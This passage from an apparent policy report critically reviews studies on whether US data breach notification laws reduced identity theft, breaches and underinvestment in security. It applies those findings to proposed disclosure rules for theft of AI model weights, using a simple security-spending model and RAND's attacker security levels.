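| Romanosky and colleagues, 2008 draft, 2002–2006 | Identity theft complaints | −0.1% | −4% to +4% |
| Romanosky and colleagues, later version, 2002–2009 | Identity theft complaints | −5.7% | −9.8% to −1.7% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood, 2005–2010 | Identity theft complaints | −5.1% | −8.9% to −1.1% |
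| Vaaler and Greenwood, 2005–2019 | Identity theft complaints | −3.1% | −8.2% to +2.4% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood, 2005–2019 | Recorded breaches, all causes | −3.9% | −24% to +21% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood, 2005–2019 | Recorded breaches, outside hacks | −0.1% | −26% to +35% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood, 2005–2019 | Records exposed | +16% | −71% to +356% |

Vaaler and Greenwood call these results "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the data are good enough to show the effect is close to zero. That is defensible for identity theft but not for recorded breaches, where the interval includes a fall of nearly a quarter, which most legislators would consider a success. The interval for exposed records runs from a fall of 71% to more than a quadrupling. A few giant breaches dominate that measure, so it provides almost no evidence about the laws' effect.

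They base their claim to precision on an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore. They set the limit at 36% of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the figures vary across states and years. For breach counts, the limit is 6.75 breaches per state per year, when the average state recorded about a dozen at most. A law that prevented half of all breaches would have counted as having no meaningful effect. For exposed records, the limit is 1.74 on a logarithmic scale, so even an 80% fall would have counted as negligible. The test for breach counts also mixes units, since it compares a limit in breaches with a coefficient in logarithms. The two researchers are more careful near the end of their article, where they say the breach counts would need a sample 2.6 to 5.5 times larger and advise against concluding definitively that the laws failed.

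Changes in reporting affect these figures as well. Fourteen states began publishing breach reports between 2005 and 2019, which made it easier for the Clearinghouse to find breaches there. Vaaler and Greenwood reran the analysis without reports from state attorneys general and again found no effect. They add that a rise in reporting is highly unlikely to have exactly cancelled a fall in breaches. But the interval is so wide that a rough cancellation would be enough to hide a fall. Leaving out the attorneys general's reports doesn't remove this problem either, because reporters can learn of breaches from notification letters, and the Clearinghouse collects press stories. If the laws raised the share of breaches that became public by a quarter, a 4% fall in recorded breaches would mean that real ones fell by 23%.

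### Did the fall in identity theft last?

Vaaler and Greenwood also repeated the other team's identity theft analysis, using the FTC's annual figures and simpler controls. For 2005 to 2010 they estimated a fall of 5.1%, very close to the earlier result. When they extended the period to 2019, the estimate shrank to 3.1% and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the laws had reduced the misuse of stolen data only for a time.

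Their year-by-year estimates don't clearly support that conclusion. The next table shows how complaints changed after a state adopted a law, compared with the year of adoption and the year before it. The figures come from a regression on the number of complaints, which gives more weight to large states.

| Years after the law | Estimated change in complaints | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9% | −17% to −1% |
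| 3 | −17% | −30% to −2% |
| 5 | −21% | −37% to −1% |
| 7 | −25% | −46% to +3% |
| 10 | −30% | −59% to +22% |

The estimated fall gets larger every time, but it is no longer statistically significant after the fifth year. The confidence intervals widen because hardly any states without a law remained for comparison in the later years. Most states had a law by 2009, and all of them did by 2018.

The laws probably did not cut identity theft by 30%, because even a law that ended all breaches could hardly do that if breaches cause about a quarter of identity theft. Large states that adopted early probably differed from late adopters in other ways that made their complaints grow more slowly. Complaints two years before adoption were already about 24% higher than in the comparison years, which hints at such differences, though the gap was just short of significance. The regression on the logarithm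 of complaints, which treats large and small states alike, gives smaller falls of about 3% after one year and 9% after ten, none of them significant. It is unknown what happened to identity theft more than about five years after a law took effect.

### Fewer breaches at the companies themselves

By contrast, *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (2024), in *MIS Quarterly*, reports that companies had significantly fewer breaches after the state laws took effect. It tracks individual companies instead of state totals and uses the laws' staggered dates in a difference-in-differences analysis. Breaches fell more at companies that relied more on sensitive customer data, operated under stricter privacy rules, or held more digital and other intangible assets. Breaches that began inside the company and attacks from outside both fell. Companies subject to the laws were also more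 likely to appoint executives with an IT background and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls, which is relevant to the question of security spending.

This is the best evidence that the laws changed what companies do. It is stronger because a duty to report should push the recorded number up, so a fall in recorded breaches suggests that real ones fell by at least as much. But a company that fears disclosure may decide that a doubtful incident wasn't a breach, or may choose not to look hard for intruders, and recorded breaches would then fall without any gain in security. In their 2008 draft, Romanosky and colleagues made a similar argument, based on the economics of pollution, that too heavy a penalty for disclosure could discourage firms from installing tools that detect breaches.

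The finding also depends on which companies count as subject to a law. Classifying companies by head office would put an out-of-state retailer with Californian customers in the untreated group for years while it was already sending notices. If researchers classify them by customers instead, large companies all come under the law at once, leaving few similar ones for comparison. The fall is statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but that doesn't show whether the laws prevented one breach in twenty or one in four.

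### Which parts of a law matter

Treating the laws as identical may hide an effect. Kesari compared the provisions of the state laws, using FTC complaints since 2000 and a method called synthetic control. For a state that adopts a provision, the researcher takes a weighted average of other states, choosing the weights so that its complaints match the adopting state's as closely as possible before the change. The gap between the two afterward is the estimated effect. The staggered version repeats this for each adopting state and averages the gaps.

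A basic duty to notify consumers and a right for victims to sue each reduced identity theft reports by about 3% to 5%. A duty to notify a state regulator and the extension of the law to encrypted data each reduced them by about 10%. Laws that required notice even of breaches with a low risk of harm increased identity theft reports by about 5%.

Kesari takes this as evidence that the laws work mainly by helping consumers limit the damage, and that provisions meant to punish companies by harming their reputations may backfire. The 5% rise could also have occurred because letters about harmless breaches prompted people to check their bank statements, discover unrelated fraud and report it, in which case the provision uncovered identity theft without causing any. The 10% fall that followed notice to regulators is more relevant to AI, because most of the AI rules and bills rely on reports to a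 government office. But the figure measures identity theft, not breaches, and a state that adds notice to its attorney general may start enforcing the law more strictly at the same time.

Other researchers haven't found the same pattern. Vaaler and Greenwood tested laws that require notice to the attorney general and found no significant change in recorded breaches, but their interval, from a fall of 25% to a rise of 39%, is too wide to rule out a 10% effect. Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws did no better than the rest. They classed a law as stricter if it applied to businesses, data brokers and government, took effect as soon as someone acquired the data, and let victims sue. Kesari also cites a 2016 regression analysis by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Maniff, who found that some provisions reduced identity theft and others increased it. With 51 laws and a dozen features to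 test, some features will look effective by chance.

An earlier, narrower study by the same author, Kesari (2022), used synthetic control to examine California's 2016 changes to its notification standards, drawing on complaints about medical identity theft to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Vaaler and Greenwood report that medical identity theft fell significantly. California had already required notices for thirteen years, so the result suggests that how a notification requirement is designed matters. But the study covers only one state, and anything else that happened in California around 2016 could have affected the result.

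### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Identity theft can fall while the number of breaches stays the same, if consumers act on breach notices. Breaches could also fall without much change in identity theft, since most identity theft has other causes.

The way researchers assign breaches to states accounts for more of it. Vaaler and Greenwood record a breach in the company's home state instead of the customers', which worsens the spillover between states. For example, hackers took data on 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, and a database organized by head office could place the whole loss in a single state. If a company is based in a state without a disclosure law, its breach counts as one that no law covered, even if the company had to notify customers in forty other states. Vaaler and Greenwood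 reduce the problem by leaving out the 500 largest listed companies, but many smaller companies also sell across state lines.

Such spillover could still explain their result. They argue that it can't, because they found an early fall in identity theft, which spillover should have hidden too. But the FTC records identity theft by the victim's state, which is the state whose law applies, while the breach database uses the company's state, which often isn't. Spillover can therefore badly blur the comparison of breach counts while leaving the identity theft comparison fairly sound.

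The standard regression also has a flaw that econometricians have come to understand only in recent years. When states adopt a law at different times, the regression compares new adopters both with states that have no law and with states that already have one. Suppose a law cuts complaints by 5 in its first year and by 10 in its second. An early state goes from 100 to 95 to 90. A later state stays at 100 for a year, then drops to 95 when its own law begins. Both states fall by 5 in that second year, so comparing them shows no effect, although the law is working in both.

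Vaaler and Greenwood checked for this with a decomposition developed by the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon, which splits the estimate into its separate comparisons. For exposed records, only 15% of the weight fell on comparisons between states that adopted a law and states that hadn't yet done so, which showed a fall of about 78%. The other 85% fell on comparisons with states that already had a law, which showed rises. Combined, they produced the small overall increase of 16%. Vaaler and Greenwood saw no problem in this, but the one clean comparison, with states that had no law yet, has the opposite sign from the result they report.

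The 78% is weak evidence because it rests on few states and a measure that a single huge breach can swing. They also ran a newer estimator designed to avoid the bad comparisons, and it showed no lasting fall in either exposed records or identity theft. Neither check works with the type of regression they used for breach counts, so they couldn't test the breach-count result this way, though it matters most here. Kesari addresses the same problem with synthetic twins and estimates that a basic law reduces identity theft by 3% to 5%, a little below the estimates of 5.7% and 6.1%.

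### The range to carry forward

Identity theft most likely fell by 3% to 6% after a state adopted a disclosure law, though a fall anywhere between zero and 10% is plausible. Two teams found an effect of about 3% to 6% for the years before 2010, and Kesari found a similar one using a different method. A law that requires notifying a regulator might have an effect near the upper end of the range. It is unclear whether the effect lasted more than about five years.

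The range for breaches is wider, from no change to a fall of about a quarter, and the evidence doesn't justify choosing a point within it. A fall of 24% is the most that fits Vaaler and Greenwood's count of recorded breaches. The identity theft estimates also support this upper limit. If the 6.1% fall in identity theft came entirely from companies preventing breaches, and breaches cause about a quarter of identity theft, breaches would have had to fall by about 23%. The MIS Quarterly article makes a fall of exactly zero less likely, at least for companies that depend on digital assets. Rising disclosure could have hidden a larger fall in breaches, but if breaches had halved, identity theft should have dropped by about 13%, more than most of the estimates allow.

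These figures all compare places or companies under a law with others not yet under it, so they miss any improvement that national companies made everywhere at once after 2003. Such a change would have left no unaffected state for comparison. If California's law alone frightened the largest firms into better security, the true effect on breaches could exceed a quarter.

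## Reading the evidence on security spending

Romanosky and colleagues found a fall in identity theft, but they had no state-by-state figures on companies' security, so changes in consumers' behavior alone could have produced it. Other researchers have looked at companies more directly, through the software they run and the people they try to hire. In most of these studies, companies responded to breach laws only slightly on average, with larger responses at big companies and those most exposed to hackers. The usual explanation is that companies fear losing customers, but there is little evidence for it. The largest increases in security hiring followed changes in the rules on fines.

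### Web servers before and after California's law

Companies seldom publish their security budgets, so Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, measured the age of their web server software instead. A web server, the program that sends a site's pages to visitors, usually also sends its own name and version number. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of websites, saves those details too. Murciano-Goroff gathered them for 213,810 American companies from 2000 to 2018 and matched each version to its release date to get the software's age in months. Old versions are risky because their flaws are public, but updating them takes work, since the site may have to go offline and older pages may stop working.

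To test California's 2002 law, he compared companies in California with companies elsewhere up to 2005, when other states' laws began to take effect. He used only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, and left out the states that border California. A florist in Ohio has hardly any Californian customers, so it has little reason to react to a Californian law. These restrictions avoid most of the spillover between states that blurred the breach counts.

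After the law, Californian companies that used Apache, a popular free web server, ran software about 0.33 months (ten days) newer than they would have without it, with a 95% interval of two to eighteen days. About a tenth of the observations have hidden version numbers, and if those companies all ran the latest version, the gain would be 0.49 months. The typical server's software was 18 or 19 months old, so the law made software 1.7% to 2.7% newer (the article's abstract gives 1.8% to 2.8%). Murciano-Goroff found no significant change among users of Microsoft's web server, but only its major version is visible, so his measure misses routine security updates.

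Companies with at least 250 employees gained more, about six weeks, or 6.6% to 7.9%. Companies with popular websites did only slightly better than the rest. These companies presumably have more to lose from bad publicity, so staff and money seem to have mattered more than fear of embarrassment.

Ten days make little practical difference. An intruder using a flaw that became public a year ago can get into a server whether its software is 18 or 19 months old. Murciano-Goroff also measured how software age relates to hacking, using Apache sites from 2005 to 2018 and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's breach records. He estimated that sites with software about 2.7 times as old had 18.5% higher odds of a hack. He describes this as the increase for each extra month of age, but his regression uses the logarithm of age. His own example fits the logarithmic reading. For a busy healthcare site, software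 a year older raises the predicted chance of a hack from about 1.0% to 1.4% a year, whereas 18.5% a month would multiply it more than sevenfold.

On that reading, the law's effect on software age would lower the odds of a hack by 0.3% to 0.5%, preventing at most one hack in 200. At the larger companies, it would prevent about one in 80. Even these figures assume that old software causes hacks, but it may only be a sign of a careless company.

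The ten-day estimate is also less certain than its margin of error suggests. All the companies under the law were in one state, and the usual calculation tends to make the margin too narrow when only one group is treated. But a web server is a small part of a company's defenses, and the law may have prompted larger purchases elsewhere. Murciano-Goroff cites a 2011 study by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, who found that hospitals in states with breach laws encrypted more of their data. Many of those laws exempted encrypted data, which gave hospitals a specific reason to encrypt it.

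In the same data, companies responded more visibly to news of a security flaw in Apache than to California's law. The news came in July 2002, two months before the governor signed the law, and led many companies in and outside the state to update at once. Average software age dropped so sharply that Murciano-Goroff used only data from the months after the drop, to avoid mistaking it for an effect of the law.

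### Announced investment and insider selling

*Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* uses companies' announcements of security investment to study nearly 4,900 listed companies from 2000 to 2017. The researchers searched filings and press releases for phrases such as "investment in cybersecurity" and counted a company as investing for three years after one appeared. They rated a state's disclosure law as strict or weak by whether it let the attorney general sue, set a deadline, named penalties and specified what a notice must contain.

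The share of companies announcing investment rose by 1.0 percentage point under strict laws and 0.2 points under weak ones. Strictness may not explain the difference, because the two intervals overlap widely and the one for strict laws runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 2.2. The effect differed more clearly by risk. After a law took effect, the share rose by 1.8 points among high-risk companies but did not rise among the others.

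However, the study classes a company as high-risk if it or a close competitor suffered a breach within three years before or after the year in question. A company that suffered a breach two years after its state's law took effect, and then spent heavily on repairs, would appear in the results as a high-risk company that invested because of the law, although the breach alone may have prompted the spending.

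An announcement is also a poor measure of spending. A company worried about looking careless may mention cybersecurity in a press release whether or not it buys anything, and another may spend a great deal without announcing it. Announcements do seem to be somewhat informative, because companies without one were 1.8 percentage points more likely to have a recorded breach the following year.

The study mainly examines executives and large shareholders who sold their own shares. It measures the losses they avoided by selling before the price fell, calculated over the year after each sale and relative to the market. These avoided losses averaged about $205,000 per company per year, and breach laws raised them by $282,000. The increase came from companies that did not announce any investment, where it was $355,000. At companies that did, the estimate was a fall of $239,000, but the margin of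 error was too wide to tell whether avoided losses changed.

Several checks suggest that breach laws caused the increase. Neither share purchases nor routine sales by people who sold in the same month every year became more profitable. Sales at financial companies, which already had a federal breach rule, did not change either. But the researchers assigned companies to states by head office. When they instead counted a company as covered once any state where it had a major subsidiary had a law, the increase shrank to $103,000.

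If the effect is real, some executives expected a public breach to hurt the share price, and the case for disclosure relies on that fear. But selling their shares was cheaper than improving security, and it left customers' data just as exposed. The SEC has prosecuted the most blatant form of this, charging Equifax executives with insider trading over the company's 2017 breach.

Companies with security specialists may have gained from the laws in other ways. *Data Innovation Complementarity and Firm Growth* (Fedyk, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) identified companies whose inventors with data-security patents also worked on other projects. Two to five years after a breach law, these companies were producing about 20 more patents a year, weighted by how often later patents cited them, against an average of 17 across all companies. Other companies' output fell by one or two. Most of the patents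 had nothing to do with security, so the figures are weak evidence about whether the companies became harder to steal from. They do suggest that a law prompts more activity at companies that already employ security specialists.

### Did Home Depot lose customers?

In September 2014, the journalist Brian Krebs reported a breach at Home Depot, the largest US home improvement retailer. Thieves had entered its network with a vendor's login, put malicious software on its cash registers, and taken 56 million card numbers over several months. Home Depot apparently learned of the breach from Krebs. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) used the case to test whether disclosure makes a company lose customers.

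The team compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, the chain's main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers could switch easily only in the first group. The breach affected every Home Depot store, so none could serve as an unaffected comparison group, and Lowe's stores were unsuitable because they would gain any customers Home Depot lost. The data covered all debit card purchases that one large bank processed at these Home Depot stores over 20 weeks, from nine weeks before the week the news broke to ten weeks after it.

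Sales at the stores near a Lowe's did not fall relative to the others. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero, and stayed close to zero when the team defined "near" as anywhere from one to six miles. It was also statistically insignificant when they analyzed busy and quiet stores separately. Hydari and colleagues concluded that if customers don't punish a company, disclosure laws may give it little reason to improve.

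The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.09 on the logarithm of sales, so the data fit anything from a 16% fall to a 19% rise. Home Depot's stores took in roughly $80 billion that year, so the study could easily have missed a lasting loss of 5%, or $4 billion a year. The estimate for store visits is more precise and limits the plausible loss of visits to about 5%.

The comparison can also detect only the loss of customers who had another store nearby. If people everywhere postponed a new kitchen or ordered tools online, sales would have fallen at both groups of stores and the difference would still be zero.

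Defenders of breach laws can add that one retailer is a weak test. Card theft costs shoppers little when the bank refunds the fraud and replaces the card, and people who need home repairs still need a hardware store. A company that sells something more personal might suffer more. Hydari and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Janakiraman and colleagues of a retailer that had a breach in only one of its sales channels. Customers of that channel spent less there, but some moved to the retailer's other channels, and the effect faded with time.

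Other evidence points to the same brief reaction. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of a matchmaking website whose users became less active and deleted photos after a breach, but not for long. It also cites a survey in which 11% of respondents had stopped dealing with a company after a breach.

Deterrence depends on what a company expects before a breach, so a mistaken fear of losing customers could work as well as a justified one. Home Depot doesn't seem to have had that fear. Its press release of September 18, 2014 warned investors about legal and repair costs but did not mention lost sales. Hackers had used a version of the same malware against Target, another big retailer, in 2013, and the publicity did not lead Home Depot to protect its registers in time.

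### Share prices after a breach

Investors could punish a company for a breach even if its customers don't. Researchers measure this by comparing the company's share price in the days around the breach announcement with the price they would expect from the market's movement. A 2019 review by Richardson and colleagues, as summarized by Bana and colleagues, put the typical short-term loss at 0.3%, apart from a few catastrophic breaches. Hilary and colleagues analyzed 266 breaches and found no significant lasting loss.

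For a company worth $100 billion, a 0.3% drop in share price is a loss of $300 million, enough to pay for a great deal of security. But an executive who expects the price to recover within days has no reason to spend that much to avoid the drop. Companies can also make the drop smaller by announcing breaches when other news is keeping reporters busy. Listed companies tend to do this, especially if the stolen data is very sensitive, according to a 2022 study by Foerderer and Schuetz that Bana and colleagues describe.

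These averages may understate what a breach costs shareholders. An announcement moves the share price only as far as it surprises investors. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* cites research by Florackis and colleagues showing that the text of annual reports can predict cyber risk, so investors may have lowered the share price of a careless company long before any breach. A few breaches also cost shareholders far more than the average. In the insider-trading study, companies that suffered a breach had more sudden falls in their share price, and an older study that Bana and colleagues cite found substantial losses when newspapers covered the breach. A cautious board might spend money to avoid a small chance of such a fall, but it is harder to establish whether many boards do.

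### Hiring after a breach

Bana and colleagues measured the response through job advertisements. They matched breaches from the Clearinghouse's list with about 200 million online job postings from 2010 to 2020 and compared 1,435 breached companies with more than 80,000 others. After a breach, a company was two percentage points more likely to advertise a security job in a given month. The effect was strongest three months after the announcement. Breaches of paper records had no such effect.

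Companies were also about two percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers or public relations staff. In the version published in 2024, Bana and colleagues add that the public relations jobs often came first. They value the extra demand for all these workers at about $62,000 a year in wages for the average company, which is less than one experienced security engineer earns. Most of the security advertisements also called for people to detect and analyze threats rather than design networks that are hard to enter.

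The study can't separate the effect of a breach from the effect of making it public, because a breach that a company kept secret would not be on the Clearinghouse's list. Publicity did seem to matter, though. When news coverage and Google searches rose sharply, as they do after only a few breaches, companies shifted their hiring toward security and away from legal and public relations roles.

Security chiefs say that breach notification laws also affect companies that haven't had a breach themselves. In 2007 a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley published interviews with seven security officers from various industries, according to *CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007), an announcement from TRUST, a research center that helped pay for the study. *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (2007), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes the results at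 length. The officers reported that the duty to notify had given them the authority to introduce access controls, auditing and encryption. Some sent their staff news of other companies' breaches, with lessons, and some organizations fixed similar weaknesses in their own systems after a "that could have been us" moment.

Seven interviews are weak evidence, particularly when the people interviewed run the departments that benefit. But those people are best placed to know how a budget argument was won, and their account would explain why comparisons between states find so little effect, because news of a breach reaches security officers in every state, whether or not their own state has a law. Winn was skeptical of such claims and noted that New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, who had reportedly seen evidence of a deterrent effect in 2007, cited no data.

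The *MIS Quarterly* article that found fewer breaches after the laws adds firmer support, because it also found changes in executive appointments and IT controls, which cost money and which outsiders can check. Those changes are also more directly tied to the laws, since they do not depend on a company having first suffered a breach.

### Regulators and fines

Regulators may influence budgets more than breaches do. In the survey *How IT and Infosec Value Privacy*, 39% of respondents reported a significant cyber incident, but the incident alone did not seem to increase the privacy budget, which rose when a regulator became involved. The survey is only suggestive, because privacy spending is not the same as security spending and regulators are more likely to get involved in serious cases.

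Stronger evidence comes from the United Kingdom. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2023) studies two changes in the powers of the Information Commissioner's Office, the national data protection regulator. From 2015, the regulator no longer had to prove substantial damage or distress before fining companies under the rules on electronic communications. In 2018, the maximum fine for data protection violations rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The paper uses more than 5,000 of the regulator's past actions to identify the industries it dealt with most, then compares job advertisements in those industries with those in others.

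In industries more exposed to the regulator, the share of job advertisements asking for cybersecurity skills rose by 26% between 2016 and 2018, relative to less exposed industries, and was up by 52% in 2019 and 2020. The increase came from companies that held and used a lot of data, and other companies showed no significant change. Companies with plenty of cash also responded more.

These figures probably overstate the effect of fines alone. The 2015 change concerned nuisance calls and messages more than stolen data, and the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, so some of the first increase may have come from companies preparing for it. The 2018 law also brought in the GDPR's duty to report breaches, so we can't tell how much of the second increase came from larger fines and how much from disclosure. Still, the timing of the increases and their concentration in heavily regulated industries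 fit a response to enforcement. Enforcement also had a downside, as up to 12% fewer companies entered the exposed industries and up to 13% more left them.

Spending more does not guarantee better security, and the reason for the spending may matter as much as the amount. Hydari and colleagues cite the security researcher Ross Anderson's 1994 comparison of American and British banks. American banks had to cover disputed card transactions unless they could show that the customer was responsible, while British banks could insist that their systems were infallible and leave the customer with the loss. The British banks spent more on security equipment, largely to demonstrate diligence, but had worse security.

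## Testing which effects carry over from personal data to model weights

In Anderson's comparison, banks had better security when they had to cover the fraud themselves. Stolen weights also differ from stolen personal data in who bears the loss. When a thief copies a store's customer records, the store keeps its records and most of its customers, while banks and merchants absorb most of the cost of the fraud. In the 2005 figures that Romanosky and colleagues cite, thieves took $6,383 from the average victim, who personally lost only $422 of it. The company that lost the data is often not one of the banks or merchants that cover the fraud, so it has little reason of its own to prevent it. A law that makes the company pay for notices, call centers and lawsuits can change its choices considerably.

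A developer that loses its weights is itself a victim. *AI Security Priorities* counts damage to the developer's business along with damage to its country's technological lead and to the public. The developer therefore already has a strong motive to protect its weights, but a weaker one than it would have if it also bore the harm to everyone else.

A developer whose model weights are stolen still has its copy and can go on selling access, so its own loss depends on who the thief is. A competitor that sold the stolen model would take customers away. An intelligence service that quietly used it to break into foreign networks would take none, though that theft might do the public far more harm.

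### Precautions by the people notified

Breach letters let people freeze their credit, and Kesari concluded that breach notification laws work mainly by helping consumers limit the damage. Customers have no equivalent precaution when a developer's model weights are stolen, because they usually have nothing to cancel.

Some organizations could still prepare. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, software makers could use the developer's copy to find and fix flaws before the thief exploits them. If it could help someone design a pathogen, companies that make DNA to order could check their orders more carefully. These steps would reduce the harm from a theft but not the number of thefts. Someone would also have to warn these organizations, and under most of the AI rules, reports go to a government office in confidence. Consumers' own precautions may explain some or all of the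 fall in identity theft, and that part of the fall is therefore not evidence that disclosure would make weights more secure.

### Lost customers and investors

Customers of an AI developer whose weights are stolen have less reason to leave than Home Depot's customers did, because the theft doesn't expose their card numbers or disrupt the service. A bank that sends confidential documents to the model might still worry that a company unable to protect its most valuable file won't protect the documents either. Large buyers can act on that worry because they negotiate contracts and can ask for audits.

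Disclosure seems to work better when buyers can compare sellers. Romanosky and colleagues cite research showing that restaurants' hygiene scores rose, and food poisoning fell, after restaurants had to display their inspection results. Diners can switch to a cleaner restaurant, but a company that wants a frontier model has only a few suppliers and can't easily tell which is safest, since a developer with no reported theft may just have been lucky.

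Pollution is a closer parallel to weight theft because it also harms outsiders. Since the late 1980s, large US polluters have had to report what they release each year. The first reports cut the average company's share price by 0.3%, and the companies with the largest falls later reduced their emissions the most, according to two studies that Romanosky and colleagues cite. That suggests investors can discipline a company for harming others. But large polluters publish a figure every year, so investors can see whether it improves. Weight thefts are rare, so investors would learn little from a year without one.

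A 0.3% fall in share price would cost the owners of a $500 billion AI developer $1.5 billion. But share prices usually recover after breach announcements, and part of any lasting fall would reflect the theft itself, which costs the owners money whether or not it is announced. Disclosure therefore adds to the company's motive to protect its weights only through the extra loss from publicity.

Customers and investors can react to a theft only if they hear of it, and only the SEC's rule would ensure that they do. Under the confidential rules, this pressure would depend on developers' fear of a leak, so it would be weaker.

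### Fines and lawsuits

Reporting laws fine developers for failing to report a theft on time, so a developer that reports on time owes nothing under the reporting rule, however careless it was. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day would therefore make it more expensive to hide a theft, but would not add to the cost of a theft that is reported on time.

A fine improves security directly only if a regulator can impose it for poor protection, which a breach report can help reveal. The EU's AI Act allows such fines, and they are large enough to matter. In the UK study by Koutroumpis and colleagues, demand for security skills rose as the regulator's powers to fine grew, which suggests that companies respond to this threat. California's maximum fine of $1 million for breaking a published safety framework would matter little to a company with billions in revenue. The protections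 for reports in Moran's bill would mostly keep those reports from leading to fines.

Lawsuits carry over poorly too. After a personal-data breach, thousands of people learn from notification letters that they may have a claim, and lawyers can represent them as a group. Nobody gets such a letter when weights are stolen. Anyone the thief later harmed would have to prove that the stolen model was responsible. Shareholders are more likely to sue, but their claim would concern what the company told them about its security, not the danger to the public.

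### Warnings to other developers

Warning similar companies about a breach may be more useful for weights than for personal data. A retailer's breach is only loosely relevant to a hospital, but the few frontier developers hold the same kind of asset, use some of the same suppliers and probably face the same thieves. According to RAND, a single targeted phishing campaign, known as Operation Aurora, compromised trade secrets at several leading US companies, including Google.

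Skilled attackers also reuse their tools. RAND describes how states spend heavily to find a flaw in widely used software, then exploit it in many operations at little extra cost. Each use risks revealing the flaw. If the first victim quickly tells the other developers how the attacker got in, they can fix the same flaw and the attacker has to pay for a new one, which makes this the only mechanism here that raises the attacker's costs.

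For this to work, the report has to describe the method of entry and reach the other developers within days. The short summaries that the state laws require probably wouldn't do either. Reports under the EU's Code of Practice are more detailed, but other developers would benefit only if officials shared the lessons.

### How much a larger loss changes spending

Apart from warnings and precautions, these mechanisms all work by making a theft more expensive for the company. A simple formula, based on one that the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, shows how much difference that makes. A company chooses its security spending, z, to minimize

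z + vL/(1 + az),

where v is the chance of a theft if the company spends nothing, L is its loss from a theft, and a measures how quickly spending reduces the chance. The chance of a theft after spending z is v/(1 + az), so the second term is the expected loss.

One more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by avL/(1 + az)². The company keeps spending until that saving falls to one dollar, which happens when

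1 + az = √(avL).

At that point the chance of theft is

v/(1 + az) = √(v/(aL)).

The chance of theft is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of L, the amount a company stands to lose, so L must quadruple before the company halves that chance.

The companies and figures in the table are hypothetical. Each company faces a 50% chance of theft if it spends nothing on security, and the first $500,000 it spends halves that chance (so a is 2 per million dollars). The added cost of disclosure is an average over the possible outcomes, so the developer's $25 million could represent a one-in-twelve chance of a $300 million fine.

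| | Frontier developer | Small retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft without a disclosure duty | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Expected cost that disclosure adds | $25 million | $5 million |
| Security spending, before and after | $15.3 million, then $15.5 million | $0.62 million, then $1.08 million |
| Chance of theft, before and after | 1.58%, then 1.56% | 22.4%, then 15.8% |
| Relative fall in the chance of theft | 1.2% | 29% |

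Disclosure doubles what the retailer stands to lose but adds only 2.5% to the developer's loss. The developer responds by spending about $200,000 more on security, perhaps enough for one more engineer. The relative falls in the chance of a breach don't depend on v or a, so they hold for any guess about the threat or the price of security. Even if spending reduces risk faster than the formula assumes, for example because (1 + az) is raised to a higher power, the developer's risk would fall by at most 2.4%. To cut the chance of theft by 24%, the largest cut consistent with the breach counts for personal data, disclosure would have to add about $730 million to the developer's loss.

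The result depends heavily on the assumed $1 billion loss. If a thief used the weights in secret and the developer lost only $50 million, the same $25 million would reduce the chance of theft by 18%. If the theft still cost $1 billion but publicity permanently took $1.5 billion off the company's value, the chance would fall by 37%. A disclosure law might matter more than the table suggests if theft costs developers less than people suppose, or if investors react more strongly than they have to other breaches.

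The formula also shows that the developer spends less on security than would be best for society. Suppose the harm to the public brings the total loss from a theft to $10 billion. Society would then want the developer to spend $49.5 million to reduce the chance of theft to 0.5%. The developer chooses 1.58%, and disclosure closes less than 2% of the gap.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes that the company already spends the right amount for its own interests, but executives may not have thought about the risk, and the security officers in the Berkeley interviews said that breach laws had helped them win an argument. The extra money might go to lawyers, or the company might look less hard for intruders so that it has nothing to report. Tight restrictions on who can use the weights also slow down research, and a developer racing its competitors may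 mind the delay more than the expense.

Another assumption, which may not hold for model weights, is that every dollar spent on security reduces the risk a little. RAND's researchers say that spending more on one kind of defense, such as blocking unauthorized code, doesn't make up for a gap in another, such as protection against physical access or bribery. They list 38 ways to steal weights. A developer that blocks 37 may gain very little against a thief who can use the last.

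### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, and for each class defines a security level (SL) that would probably stop those attacks. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most attacks in the corresponding class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same classes in 2026.

| Class of attack | Resources behind it | Matching level | Examples of what the level requires |
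|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| Professional opportunist | One skilled hacker, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | Weights stored only on servers, testing by outsiders |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or a member of staff | SL3 | Software that makes copying the weights hard, several people approving sensitive access |
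| Ordinary state operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million | SL4 | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| Top-priority state operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

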